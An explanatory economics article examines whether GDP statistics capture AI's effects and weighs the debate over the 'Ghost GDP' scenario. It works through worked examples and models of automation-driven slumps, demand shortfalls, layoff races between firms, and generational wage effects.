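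If all of that improvement had passed into final products, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasurement of AI has yet moved the headline numbers much. The actual effect is probably far smaller, because most AI output is an intermediate input, and its quality adds to GDP only when the buyer uses it to produce more or better output. Their quality adjustment also relies on benchmark tests, but Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that GDP measures market transactions, which depend on what buyers want as well as on what a technology can do.

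The same estimates show how misleading real dollar figures can be. Korinek and McKelvey value the US AI sector's output, net of inputs such as electricity, at $251 billion in 2025. In 2023 dollars, the figure is $31.2 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy produces. The growth rate behind that number may be sound, but the level is not meaningful as a share of GDP. BEA similarly warns that its own chained-dollar figures exaggerate the importance of products like computers and do not add up to total GDP. In the second year of the example, accounting would be 200 and everything else 900 in first-year dollars, for a total of 1,100, but chained GDP would be 1,060.

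*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that in 2022 and 2023, prices in the most AI-intensive US industries rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in other industries, after allowing for earlier trends. The paper does not claim that AI caused the difference. That would be surprising, because fewer than 4 percent of US businesses were using AI to produce goods and services in 2023, a period when inflation was unusually high and uneven.

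### Where the measurements go wrong

Statisticians rarely count units of a service, so any error in the price index becomes an error in real output.

When a product that households buy gets better and the price index misses the improvement, measured real GDP is too low. Korinek and McKelvey cite research showing that the US consumer price index overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones. Riley reports that new methods in Britain, including a better price index for telecoms, reduced the estimated slowdown in productivity growth after 2008 by a quarter of a percentage point.

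Statisticians can adjust for quality with a hedonic index, which estimates how much of a price reflects each of a product's features. This works best for goods with stable features that are easy to list, such as cars. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, find almost no work within official statistics on the quality of AI-assisted services. Legal advice has no standard unit. If AI takes over the simplest documents, a survey of lawyers' fees may show prices rising, because only the difficult work is left. Statisticians often value government services at what they cost to provide, so an agency that uses AI to process the same number of claims for less money can appear to produce less.

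Real GDP can also be overstated, for example when a company replaces its telephone staff with a worse chatbot, keeps its prices the same, and the price index doesn't reflect the decline in service. Counting documents would not solve the measurement problem in law. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* argues that when both sides in a dispute use AI, neither gains a lasting advantage, so twice as many filings may benefit nobody.

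GDP by definition leaves out free AI services, so it understates what people receive. Even the cost of running these services can disappear from the total. If an AI company spends 10 on electricity for users who pay nothing, the power company's value added rises by 10 and the AI company's falls by 10.

Economists have tried to estimate the benefit missing from measured output by asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2026. They offered each person a random amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the answers, they estimated that users value access at an average of $124.50 a month. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus (the value to users beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year,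 up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the series, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average user valued the tools slightly less.

The $183 billion is about 0.6 percent of GDP, and the increase over the year is about 0.2 percent. These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. The median user in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if every user had valued it at that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion. However, 12 percent of people refused even $500, and the calculation counts AI as worth no more than that to them. The offers were also hypothetical. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, so part of what they valued may already be in GDP as higher output or pay.

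Adding the $183 billion to GDP would also not give a better total, because GDP values everything else at the price people paid. People would pay more than that for many ordinary things, such as tap water, and a consistent total would have to include the surplus on all of them.

Measured GDP falls when work moves from firms into households, as when a parent takes over from a day-care center. If the households in the example stop buying accounting and prepare their own tax returns with a free chatbot, both nominal and real GDP fall from 1,000 to 900. No price index can correct this, because no sale is left to record. If the accountants later find equally productive jobs elsewhere, GDP returns to 1,000 and households still have their tax returns.

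Households already do a large amount of unpaid work that GDP doesn't count. SemiAnalysis cites an estimate by Britain's statistical office that this work is worth 63.1 percent of GDP. Work can also move in the other direction, from households into the market. When a household starts paying an AI service to plan trips it used to plan itself, measured GDP rises by more than the total amount of planning does.

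It is hard to say how much GDP could disappear in this way. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI could substantially help with or take over tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in US labor, or almost 5 percent of GDP. It calls this exposed labor, not missing output, and finds that most of the evidence so far shows AI assisting workers rather than replacing them. Much of this work is also done for firms, and GDP does not fall merely because a firm stops buying an input and does the work itself.

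### Is GDP becoming a poor guide?

Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI could make measured output fall while people's lives improve. A chatbot that correctly tells a patient they do not need an appointment saves time and removes a transaction from GDP. Coyle and Poquiz borrow the term "output-saving" technical change for such innovations. If enough services changed in this way, an economy could seem to stagnate while its residents received more help than before. Korinek and McKelvey worry that central banks and finance ministries that rely on conventional statistics could be slow to notice a rapid rise in what AI can produce, and unprepared if AI began to replace workers and reduce the tax revenue from their wages.

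The usual reply is that GDP was never meant to measure welfare, a point Kuznets made in his 1934 report to the Senate. Coyle and Poquiz largely agree, and describe the gap between output and welfare as a known limitation of GDP. Earlier fears that statisticians were missing the benefits of the internet also proved exaggerated. The studies that Korinek and McKelvey review found real measurement errors, but ones too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different because it may replace human labor, whereas earlier digital technology depended on people's time and attention for its value.

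The reply holds for free chatbots and tax returns that people prepare themselves, which are outside GDP by definition. It does not hold when a price index misses an 80 percent fall in the price of something households buy, because real GDP is supposed to reflect that fall. Anyone who forecasts that GDP will decline because skilled work becomes nearly free therefore has to specify whether households will stop buying the service or statisticians will misjudge its price. If households stop buying it, the drop in GDP is a poor measure of their living standards but an accurate record of lost market income, and governments cannot tax the value of a free chatbot to replace the revenue they collected from accountants' wages.

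## The dispute over "Ghost GDP"

SemiAnalysis fears that GDP will miss useful work done by AI. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, is the best-known story of an AI crisis and raises almost the opposite concern, that GDP will include AI's output while most people get nothing from it. It is written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini developed the idea with Alap Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, and calls it a scenario, not a prediction. The Dow fell 800 points on the Monday after the memo came out, and Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks the memo may have played a part.

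### A boom, then a recession

In the scenario, AI coding tools become so good in late 2025 that companies start writing their own software and laying off office staff. Profits and share prices rise, and firms spend the savings on more AI. Displaced workers take worse jobs, which pushes down pay in those jobs. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Households cut back, and the companies that sell to them protect their margins by automating further. In 2027 software companies default on their loans, the losses spread to life insurers, and investors begin to doubt that people with excellent credit will repay their mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak.

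Citrini defines "Ghost GDP" as output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". In the memo, GDP does not keep rising throughout the crisis, although the phrase suggests that it does.

| Time in the scenario | Output | Jobs and markets |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Nominal GDP grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate, and output per hour grows at rates last seen in the 1950s | Layoffs begin, real wage growth collapses, the S&P 500 nears 8,000 |
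| By the second quarter of 2027 | Real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row | Professionals who still have jobs save more |
| Second half of 2027 | No figure | New jobless claims reach 487,000, loans default, markets crash in November |
| June 2028 | No figure, but "The output is still there" | Unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the labor share is 46 percent, down from 56 percent in 2024 |

Many accounts of the scenario miss this sequence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, says Ghost GDP inflates the national accounts but does not mention that real GDP falls. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom AND an Economic and Market* lists the strong nominal growth and the recession together, without noting that the growth comes first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, treats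 real wealth as "way up" throughout.

These readings arise because the memo has productivity still surging in 2028. Productivity is output per hour, so it can rise while output falls if hours fall faster. US unemployment was about 4.3 percent when the memo appeared. A rise to 10.2 percent would cut employment by about 6 percent if the labor force stayed the same size. Productivity growth of 3 percent a year for two years would roughly offset the effect on output. Citrini's figures therefore don't determine whether real GDP is higher or lower in mid-2028 than in 2026.

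### From layoffs to a slump

Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* separates the memo's claims about which businesses AI will disrupt from its claim that the whole economy will then crash. Citrini gives no explicit model for the crash, so readers have to work out its assumptions. It seems to need five:

1. AI displaces office workers faster than they can find comparable jobs.
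2. Those workers cut their spending sharply.
3. The people who gain from AI do not spend enough to make up for it.
4. Weak sales lead firms to automate more, and nothing interrupts the cycle.
5. Central banks and governments fail to replace the lost spending.

**Displacement.** Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and level off later. Job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier, and the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. Flight also expects a shortage of computing power to slow automation, since firms will keep their staff if AI costs more. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO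 was wrong*).

AI's effect on employment may not be zero. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) re-estimated two comparisons of US employment and could not rule out that all the time AI saves has turned into lost employment. But workers report saving only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, so even then the loss would be roughly 2 percent, about a third of the fall in Citrini's scenario. The loss could be larger if AI agents do a lot of work that surveys of workers miss.

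In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at in-person care. To provide the care that a person gives in an hour, the AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, is a reason to expect jobs but not good pay, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. The product manager in Citrini's scenario also finds a job, but at a quarter of the old salary.

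Citrini assumes that white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary consumer spending, and that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts that spending by 3 to 4 percent. If 2 percent of these workers, with average spending habits, stopped buying anything discretionary, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. For it to fall by 3 or 4 percent, the people who lose their jobs must be unusually big spenders, or people who still have jobs must cut back too. The memo describes frightened professionals saving more. It also points out that the top 10 percent of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, but that group includes many shareholders, who gain from the boom.

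Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Workers lose $30 million, but no income disappears, because AI suppliers receive an extra $15 million and the company's owners or customers receive the other $15 million. If owners receive the full $30 million, and people spend as they do in the example economy, workers cut their consumption by $27 million and owners increase theirs by only $12 million.

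Krugman expects the gainers' extra spending to offset the losers' cuts, because cheaper products raise the real income of everyone whose job is safe. This might not hold if the losers had so much debt that they had to cut back unusually hard, but he sees no evidence of that. However, if owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, moving income from workers to owners lowers consumption even when nobody is in debt. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* builds a formal model on this difference in spending.

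The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, doubts that anyone would stop spending in a world with such advanced AI. He argues that there would be remarkable new things to buy, and that falling prices would make people's savings worth more, which economists call the Pigou effect. New products are a good answer to the worry that the rich already have everything they want. The Pigou effect is less reassuring, because falling prices also make debts harder to repay, and Citrini's displaced professionals have large mortgages.

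Citrini writes that the cycle of layoffs, weak sales and more automation has "no natural brake". Albrecht replies that prices are the brake. When a software company loses revenue because its customers can build their own tools, those customers save money. Cheaper services attract more buyers and leave people with more to spend on other things. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose. Mowshowitz adds that a company that replaces $100 of labor with $70 of AI would soon pay $7 and then $0.70, leaving large savings to pass on.

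This reply is strong when prices fall because costs have fallen, since buyers then have money left over. It is weaker when prices fall because sales are poor everywhere, since wages and profits then tend to fall too, and people can afford no more than before.

In the memo, cutting interest rates to zero does not help because an AI agent still does a $180,000 manager's work for $200 a month. That confuses one worker's income with total spending. A rate cut can prevent a recession without restoring the manager's job, as long as it gets someone to borrow and spend more. Cowen argues that other people would invest the money the central bank created, and that monetary policy could fail only if there were little worth investing in or buying. In the scenario there are plenty of investments, and the ten-year interest rate falls only to 3.2 percent, well above zero.

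Economists at the New York Fed also associate the AI investment boom with a higher neutral (or natural) interest rate, which would give the central bank more room to cut rates. In Liberty Street Economics (2026), they caution that the boom may be narrower than it appears from the totals and that changes in household saving are hard to predict. Governments could also tax the gains and give money to people who would spend it. In the memo, the crisis deepens partly because politicians cannot agree to do this. In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah calls for a tax on AI windfalls and warns that without one, rising unemployment will reduce consumption.

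### What the identity proves

Flight and Albrecht also make a shorter argument that would settle the dispute without this evidence. It relies on the accounting identity that output, income and spending are equal in the national accounts. Flight argues that if real GDP rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Albrecht makes the same point from the income side, saying that if a data center does the work of 10,000 office workers, someone owns it and earns the revenue.

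Both are right, and no output can be a "ghost" in Citrini's sense. The closest thing is unsold goods, which GDP includes as inventory investment. But firms soon stop producing goods they cannot sell, and most of what AI produces is services, which cannot be stored.

But the identity also holds in a recession, as it did when worried households cut the example economy's output to 833. It rules out a future in which output keeps rising while total spending collapses, though it allows one in which both fall, as Citrini describes for early 2027.

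Flight considers that possibility and writes that a lasting contraction requires labor income to fall with no compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. This is a prediction about how people and governments will behave, so it needs evidence. Flight also suggests that a large enough fall in demand would take near-total automation, but the accounts do not require this. A moderate shift of income from workers to owners would be enough if nothing offset it.

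Consumer spending can collapse while investment booms if investment rises by enough, so Albrecht overreaches in a different way by arguing that it cannot. A better objection, which Albrecht quotes from another economist, is that investing in AI makes sense only if people have the income to buy what it produces. Firms may buy AI just to cut costs, but they seem unlikely to keep building data centers for a shrinking market.

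### Which versions add up

Suppose AI raises potential output in the example economy from 1,000 to 1,100, and the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, the same ten-point drop as in Citrini's memo. Workers still consume 90 percent of their income and owners 40 percent, so consumption falls from 70 to 65 percent of output. The government still buys 100, and interest rates do not change.

| | Before AI | Investment boom | Slump | Impossible |
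|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential output | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Consumption | 700 | 676 | 557 | 557 |
| Investment | 200 | 264 | 200 | 200 |
| Government purchases | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total spending | 1,000 | 1,040 | 857 | 857 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,040 | 857 | 1,100 |

In the investment boom, GDP grows by 4 percent although consumption falls. Unemployment can be high because AI does more of the work and the economy produces 60 less than it could. Strong exports would have the same effect as strong investment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more extreme combination of growth and unemployment, in which GDP grows by 15 percent a year while almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

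In the slump, investment does not rise, and output settles at 857, the level at which 65 percent of output plus 300 equals output. The last column combines output of 1,100 with spending of 857, which balances only if 243 of unsold goods pile up every year.

Citrini's memo is consistent if it describes a boom in 2026 and a slump from 2027, and if "The output is still there" means that the economy could still produce that output. If the memo instead means that GDP keeps rising after total spending has collapsed, it contradicts itself.

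Whether the slump is plausible depends on how much other spending would rise. In the United States, ten percent of GDP is about $3 trillion a year. If that much income moved from workers to owners, consumption would fall by about $1.5 trillion at the example's spending rates. Albrecht points to the hundreds of billions that technology companies spend on data centers in the scenario as a sign that demand would hold up. But the memo's figure is $600 billion to $800 billion a year, and Flight put actual AI investment at $650 billion in early 2026. The scenario therefore adds at most $150 billion to what firms were already spending, and some of that would go to imported equipment. Other investment, government spending, exports or spending by richer shareholders would have to fill most of the gap.

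Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, judged that rising share prices had so far supported US spending more than AI investment had. A 38 percent fall in the S&P 500 would reverse that support, which helps explain why Citrini's slump gets worse after the November 2027 crash. It does not explain how the recession starts, because real GDP is already falling by the second quarter of 2027, months before the crash and the surge in jobless claims. At that point, AI investment is still strong and the central bank still has room to cut interest rates.

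## How automation can make real output fall

Automation can lower real output by moving income from people who spend most of it to people who spend a smaller share. Suppose it moves 100 from wages to profits in the example economy, so that workers and owners each receive 500 of the 1,000. Workers, who consume 90 percent of their income, now plan to consume 450, and owners, who consume 40 percent, plan to consume 200. Planned consumption falls from 700 to 650.

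With income split equally, households consume 65 cents of each dollar. When firms cut production by the unsold 50, consumption falls by another 32.5, and each later round of cuts is 65 percent as large as the one before. If investment and government purchases stay at 300, output settles at 300 divided by 0.35, the share of each dollar that households do not consume. The result is about 857, as in the slump version of Citrini's scenario.

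Wages are then about 429, which is 171 less than workers started with. Owners also receive 429. Automation first moved 100 to them, but they end up only 29 better off because firms sell less.

An extra 50 of investment, government purchases or exports would prevent the slump, since 350 / 0.35 = 1,000. If automation has also raised potential output to 1,100, reaching it takes an extra 85, since 385 / 0.35 = 1,100. Redistribution would also work, but the government would have to move 100 from owners to workers to add 50 of spending, because each dollar moved raises consumption by only 50 cents. The argument over an AI slump is therefore mostly about who would add the missing 50 of spending and whether anything would prompt them to.

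### One technology, two outcomes

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build a full model around this shift in income. Production in their economy consists of many tasks. Workers can do any of them, while capital, such as computers and the AI that runs on them, can do only some. Advances in AI raise the share of tasks that capital can do, and firms automate all of these because capital is cheaper. Output is

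Y = (γₖK / J)^J × (γₗL / (1 − J))^(1 − J)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor, γₖ and γₗ are their productivities, and J is the share of tasks that firms automate. Capital is spread over the automated tasks and labor over the rest. Every task receives the same share of spending, so J is also the share of income that goes to capital, and the labor share is 1 − J.

Workers in the model spend all their pay and own no assets. Owners live on the income from capital. They value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Nominal wages adjust slowly, so weak spending can put people out of work.

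Suppose the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged. All the wages firms pay come back to them as sales, but what they pay owners comes back only if someone consumes or invests it. Output therefore settles where owners' income, J × Y, equals owners' consumption plus investment. At a fixed interest rate, owners' income is the only thing automation changes that affects either of these. J × Y has to stay the same, so when J rises, Y must fall in proportion.

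In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43. Output falls to 0.40 / 0.43, or 93 percent, of its old level, although the same technology could have raised it by 10 percent. Income starts out split 60:40, as in the example economy, so the results scale easily to an output of 1,000.

| | Before AI | Interest rate stays fixed | Full employment, after new investment |
|---|---|---|---|
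| Output | 1,000 | 930 | 1,100 |
| Wages | 600 | 530 | 627 |
| Capital income | 400 | 400 | 473 |

Workers bear the whole loss in the slump. Their income falls by almost 12 percent, and the paper's equations imply that employment falls by about 13 percent. A three-point fall in the labor share reduces output more in the paper's model than in the example economy, where it would cut output to 952, because workers in the model spend every dollar they earn.

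Weak demand also reduces what the economy could produce. Firms with poor sales see no reason to add capital, and without new capital the extra automation raises potential output by less than 1 percent. Output is about 7.5 percent below the potential of the existing capital stock and about 15 percent below its full-employment path.

Each firm still has good reason to automate. At the paper's parameter values, capital does a newly automated task for about 23 percent less than workers did, so firms that automate sell more, while those that don't sell at least 7 percent less. If the saving were smaller than 7 percent, even the firms that automate would lose sales. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity because every firm cuts its costs to sell more, but all of them sell less.

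The outcome reverses if the central bank sets whatever interest rate keeps everyone employed. Firms invest heavily to use the new technology, and output rises as they add capital. Consumption falls at first, especially among workers, but wages end up about 4.5 percent higher than before AI, despite the smaller labor share.

This policy can cause inflation early on. If all the automation happened before any new capital was in place, employers would keep everyone on only if real wages fell by about 4 percent. Employers seldom cut pay in dollar terms, so most of the fall has to come through higher prices. Economists usually expect rising productivity to hold prices down, and in the model it does so later, once investment has raised output per worker. A central bank that allowed no inflation would have to accept unemployment in the early years. The trade-off between inflation and unemployment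 is sharpest when a technology displaces many people but improves productivity only a little.

### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

The investment boom first pushes up the natural interest rate. When the boom ends, the economy has a lower labor share and weaker consumption, and the natural rate falls below where it began. The central bank has to cut rates to keep people employed, and it may reach the zero lower bound before it has cut them enough.

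Suppose that in the example economy, each percentage point cut from the interest rate adds 20 to investment. Reaching the potential output of 1,100 requires 85 of extra spending, or a cut of 4.25 points. A central bank that starts at 5 percent can make that cut. If it starts at 1.5 percent, cutting to zero adds only 30, and output reaches only 943 (330 / 0.35). The same technology and the same shift in income can therefore produce a boom or a slump, depending on how far the central bank can cut rates.

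Fornaro and Wolf's simulation of this trap starts with a real interest rate on bonds of only 0.5 percent and sets a floor of zero. The natural rate drops below the floor after some years, and employment, output and investment all weaken. In practice the floor applies to the nominal rate. If people expect inflation of 2 percent, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2 percent, so a central bank has more room to cut than in the simulation. Today's investment boom is weak evidence for or against this risk, because in the model rates rise during the boom and hit the floor only afterwards.

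Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, and paying for it by taxing owners. In their example, a subsidy of 5 percent of firms' wage bill would bring the labor share back from 57 to 60 percent. It would also ease the early inflation by lowering the cost of employing people.

They write that they are not predicting a slump or even calling it the most likely outcome, and they describe their parameter values as highly speculative. The model has no foreign trade, and its AI only automates existing tasks. If AI also sped up scientific discovery, they note, people might expect faster growth, and both investment and owners' consumption could rise. The slump occurs in the model only if labor's share of income falls, owners save most of what they gain, wages adjust slowly, and the central bank cannot or does not respond.

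### An automation race between firms

A firm that replaces its staff loses few of its own customers, because its former employees bought most of their goods elsewhere. "The AI Layoff Trap" by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, summarized in Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), builds a model on this observation. The model's main result is that competing firms automate more than they would if they decided together, and that both workers and owners lose from this.

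In the model, N identical firms each choose the share α of their tasks to automate. Replacing a worker saves a firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the firms' products by ℓ, the part of the wage that the worker doesn't recover through a new job or benefits, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend on these products. Sales are divided equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N in revenue, and its rivals lose the rest. Each further task is less suitable for AI and costs more to convert, and the last one costs kα.

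A firm acting alone automates until the saving equals the costs it bears itself:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

If all the firms decided together to maximize their total profit, they would count the whole loss of spending:

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ) / k.

The gap between the two choices is ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k. It is zero for a monopoly and grows with the number of competitors.

One of the model's illustrations has seven firms, a wage of 1, AI that costs 0.30 per task, and k equal to 1. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the firms' products. Each automated task therefore saves the firm 0.70 but reduces spending on all seven firms' products by 0.35, of which that firm loses 0.05. Firms automate 65 percent of their tasks when each decides alone, but would automate only 35 percent if they decided together. Other customers spend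 10 regardless of how much the firms automate. If each firm produces one unit, the totals are as follows.

| | No automation | Firms decide together | Firms decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Units produced | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Revenue | 13.5 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| Price per unit | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.70 |
| Workers' income | 7.0 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Profits | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

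A promise among firms to automate less would not help, because each firm earns more by automating 65 percent of its tasks whatever the others do. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not help either, because each changes how much firms earn but not what they gain from automating one more task. A tax of 0.30 per automated task would work, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

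Real output stays the same throughout the table because AI does the same work as the people it replaces, and the price falls until customers buy everything. The lost demand lowers prices and revenue, so nominal output falls by 12 percent. In an extension of the model where AI produces more per task than people do, real output rises. Albrecht says falling prices would stop a spiral of layoffs and weak sales, and here they fully prevent the lost demand from reducing real output.

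Whether owners lose also depends on what they buy. Profits are 6.6 when firms decide alone and 6.9 when they decide together, but prices are lower when they decide alone. Measured in units of the firms' own products, profits are 3.89 when firms decide alone and 3.84 when they decide together. If the seven firms represent the whole economy, and owners buy the same goods as everyone else, the race makes owners slightly richer and only workers become poorer.

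The race can reduce real output only if something stops prices from falling. If the price stayed at 1.93, firms with revenue of 11.9 would sell about 6.2 units instead of 7, and they would need even fewer workers. In that case, the race model explains why income might shift away from workers faster than is good even for firms, but output falls because prices or wages adjust slowly, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

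The gap between separate and joint choices also closes once AI becomes cheap enough. If s − ℓ is at least k, firms deciding together would automate everything too. An automation tax then has no purpose, as Suan Dusit University explains, and the question becomes how to return some of the profits to households.

### What owners do with the money

In the basic version of the layoff model, spending by everyone except workers is fixed, so neither the owners' extra profits nor the fees paid to AI companies are spent on the firms' products. In practice, the people who receive this money would spend part of it.

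Suppose that owners spend half of their profits on the firms' products. The first task that a firm automates then removes 0.35 of workers' spending and adds 0.35 of owners' spending, so total demand does not change. Yet firms deciding alone automate 61 percent of their tasks instead of 35 percent. Later tasks are expensive to convert and add little to profits or owners' spending, but workers lose as much from each one as from the first. The gap disappears only as the share of profits that owners spend approaches 100 percent.

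Both models therefore depend heavily on how much shareholders spend. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, tries to estimate the net effect on consumption in the United States today. The wealthiest tenth of households own 87 percent of corporate shares. Research at the Federal Reserve found that the top fifth of earners spend 0.8 cents of an extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else 7.5 cents. Combining these figures gives 1.6 cents of consumption for each dollar of AI gains that goes to shareholders. Bayraktar adds 0.5 cents for pay increases among workers in general and subtracts 2.5 cents for pay lost by workers exposed to AI. The result is a net fall in consumption of 0.36 cents per dollar.

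If AI gains came to 10 percent of GDP, the gap would be 0.036 percent of GDP, or about $11 billion a year. The two figures for pay are assumptions, so the gap could turn out to be a surplus. It would be one if the general pay increase were 0.9 cents instead of 0.5.

The estimate also treats a dollar of wealth like a dollar of yearly income, which probably makes shareholders look thriftier than they are. If investors pay $20 for a share of a company that will earn $1 a year indefinitely, each dollar of lasting annual profit creates $20 of wealth. At 1.6 cents per dollar of wealth, shareholders would spend about 33 cents more a year, close to the 40 cents that owners spend in the example economy. For workers, the 2.5-cent figure includes all the pay that exposed workers lose, even any part they would have saved, because Bayraktar weights their pay separately. The calculation is better evidence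 that demand could rise or fall than that the United States has a small shortfall of demand.

### Debt and defaults

The workers in Fornaro and Wolf's model have no debts, but in practice debt could deepen a slump that had already begun. When output in the example falls to 857, wages drop from 600 to 429. If workers owe 100 a year on their mortgages, the payments rise from 17 to 23 percent of their wages, and the families with the largest loans have to cut their other spending the most.

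Some borrowers will default. A bank that loses part of its capital this way makes fewer loans, including to firms and households that are still financially sound. If this cuts investment by 20, output falls from 857 to 800 (280 / 0.35). The defaults themselves do not reduce total spending, since they leave borrowers with more money and lenders with less.

If prices and wages drop by 10 percent, a fixed mortgage payment rises by about 11 percent relative to a worker's earnings. Falling prices also make the zero lower bound more harmful. When the nominal interest rate is zero and people expect prices to fall by 2 percent a year, the real rate is 2 percent, even though the economy may need a negative one. Debt burdens, falling prices and bank failures worsened one another in the early 1930s. The price cuts that allow every unit to be sold in the layoff model could therefore make matters worse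 if displaced workers have large debts.

Debt amplifies a fall in spending that has another cause. It matters most if the people who lose income are also heavy borrowers, as in Citrini's scenario, and if their lenders have too little capital to absorb the losses. A central bank that can still cut interest rates can relieve borrowers and support spending.

### When workers do the saving

Automation can also lower output even when everything produced is sold and anyone who wants a job has one. The economists Laurence Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs worked out how in a 2015 model called "Robots Are Us". People in the model work and save when they are young, then spend all their savings before they die. The savings of the young therefore pay for the next generation's capital.

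In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff describes what happens when computer code becomes more durable. At first, programmers' pay rises, more people become programmers, and the economy booms. But old code keeps working, and as it accumulates, firms need fewer people to write new code. Young programmers then compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Their wages fall, they save less, and the capital stock shrinks. In some cases the economy eventually produces less than it would have if code had not become more durable.

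Suppose that in a version of the example economy, AI raises output by 5 percent with the existing capital but cuts the labor share from 60 to 50 percent. Retired people own all the capital and spend it down, and each generation replaces it in proportion to its wages. After the change, output rises with the square root of capital.

| | Capital (start = 100) | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | 600 |
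| Generation that adopts AI | 100 | 1,050 | 525 |
| Next generation | 88 | 982 | 491 |
| The one after | 82 | 950 | 475 |
| Long run | 77 | 919 | 459 |

The people who own capital when AI arrives gain, and everyone born later is poorer. If AI had raised output by 10 percent at the start instead of 5, output would have settled at 1,008. The break-even point is an initial rise of about 9.5 percent. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds a similar pattern under some assumptions, with small improvements in robots permanently lowering living standards and large ones raising them. Harm is more likely when people save little, when buyers readily switch between goods that robots can make and goods they cannot, and when workers depend heavily on traditional capital. The paper also finds that the government can make every generation better off by redistributing income between generations.

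*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, by Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, finds that raising the productivity of investment in robots can, after a generation, reduce even the robots' own output, because workers whose wages have fallen can finance fewer robots.

Kotlikoff describes this as demand destroying supply, since the young cannot afford to buy enough capital. In national accounting terms, potential output falls and there is no output gap. Cutting interest rates to encourage consumption would deepen the fall, because the economy already saves too little. Fornaro and Wolf's slump has the opposite cause, because their owners save too much while their workers save nothing. In "Robots Are Us", workers do all the saving and owners spend everything. A shift of income from workers to owners lowers output in both models, but the two explanations cannot both apply to the same owners.

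*Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* shows that long-run growth under automation depends on this assumption. If wages are the only source of investment, automation holds wages down and the economy eventually stops growing. If instead a single type of household earns all the income and plans for the indefinite future, automation can sustain growth even without further technological progress. Kotlikoff thinks such a household is a fiction and sees little evidence that people in rich countries provide for later generations on any significant scale.

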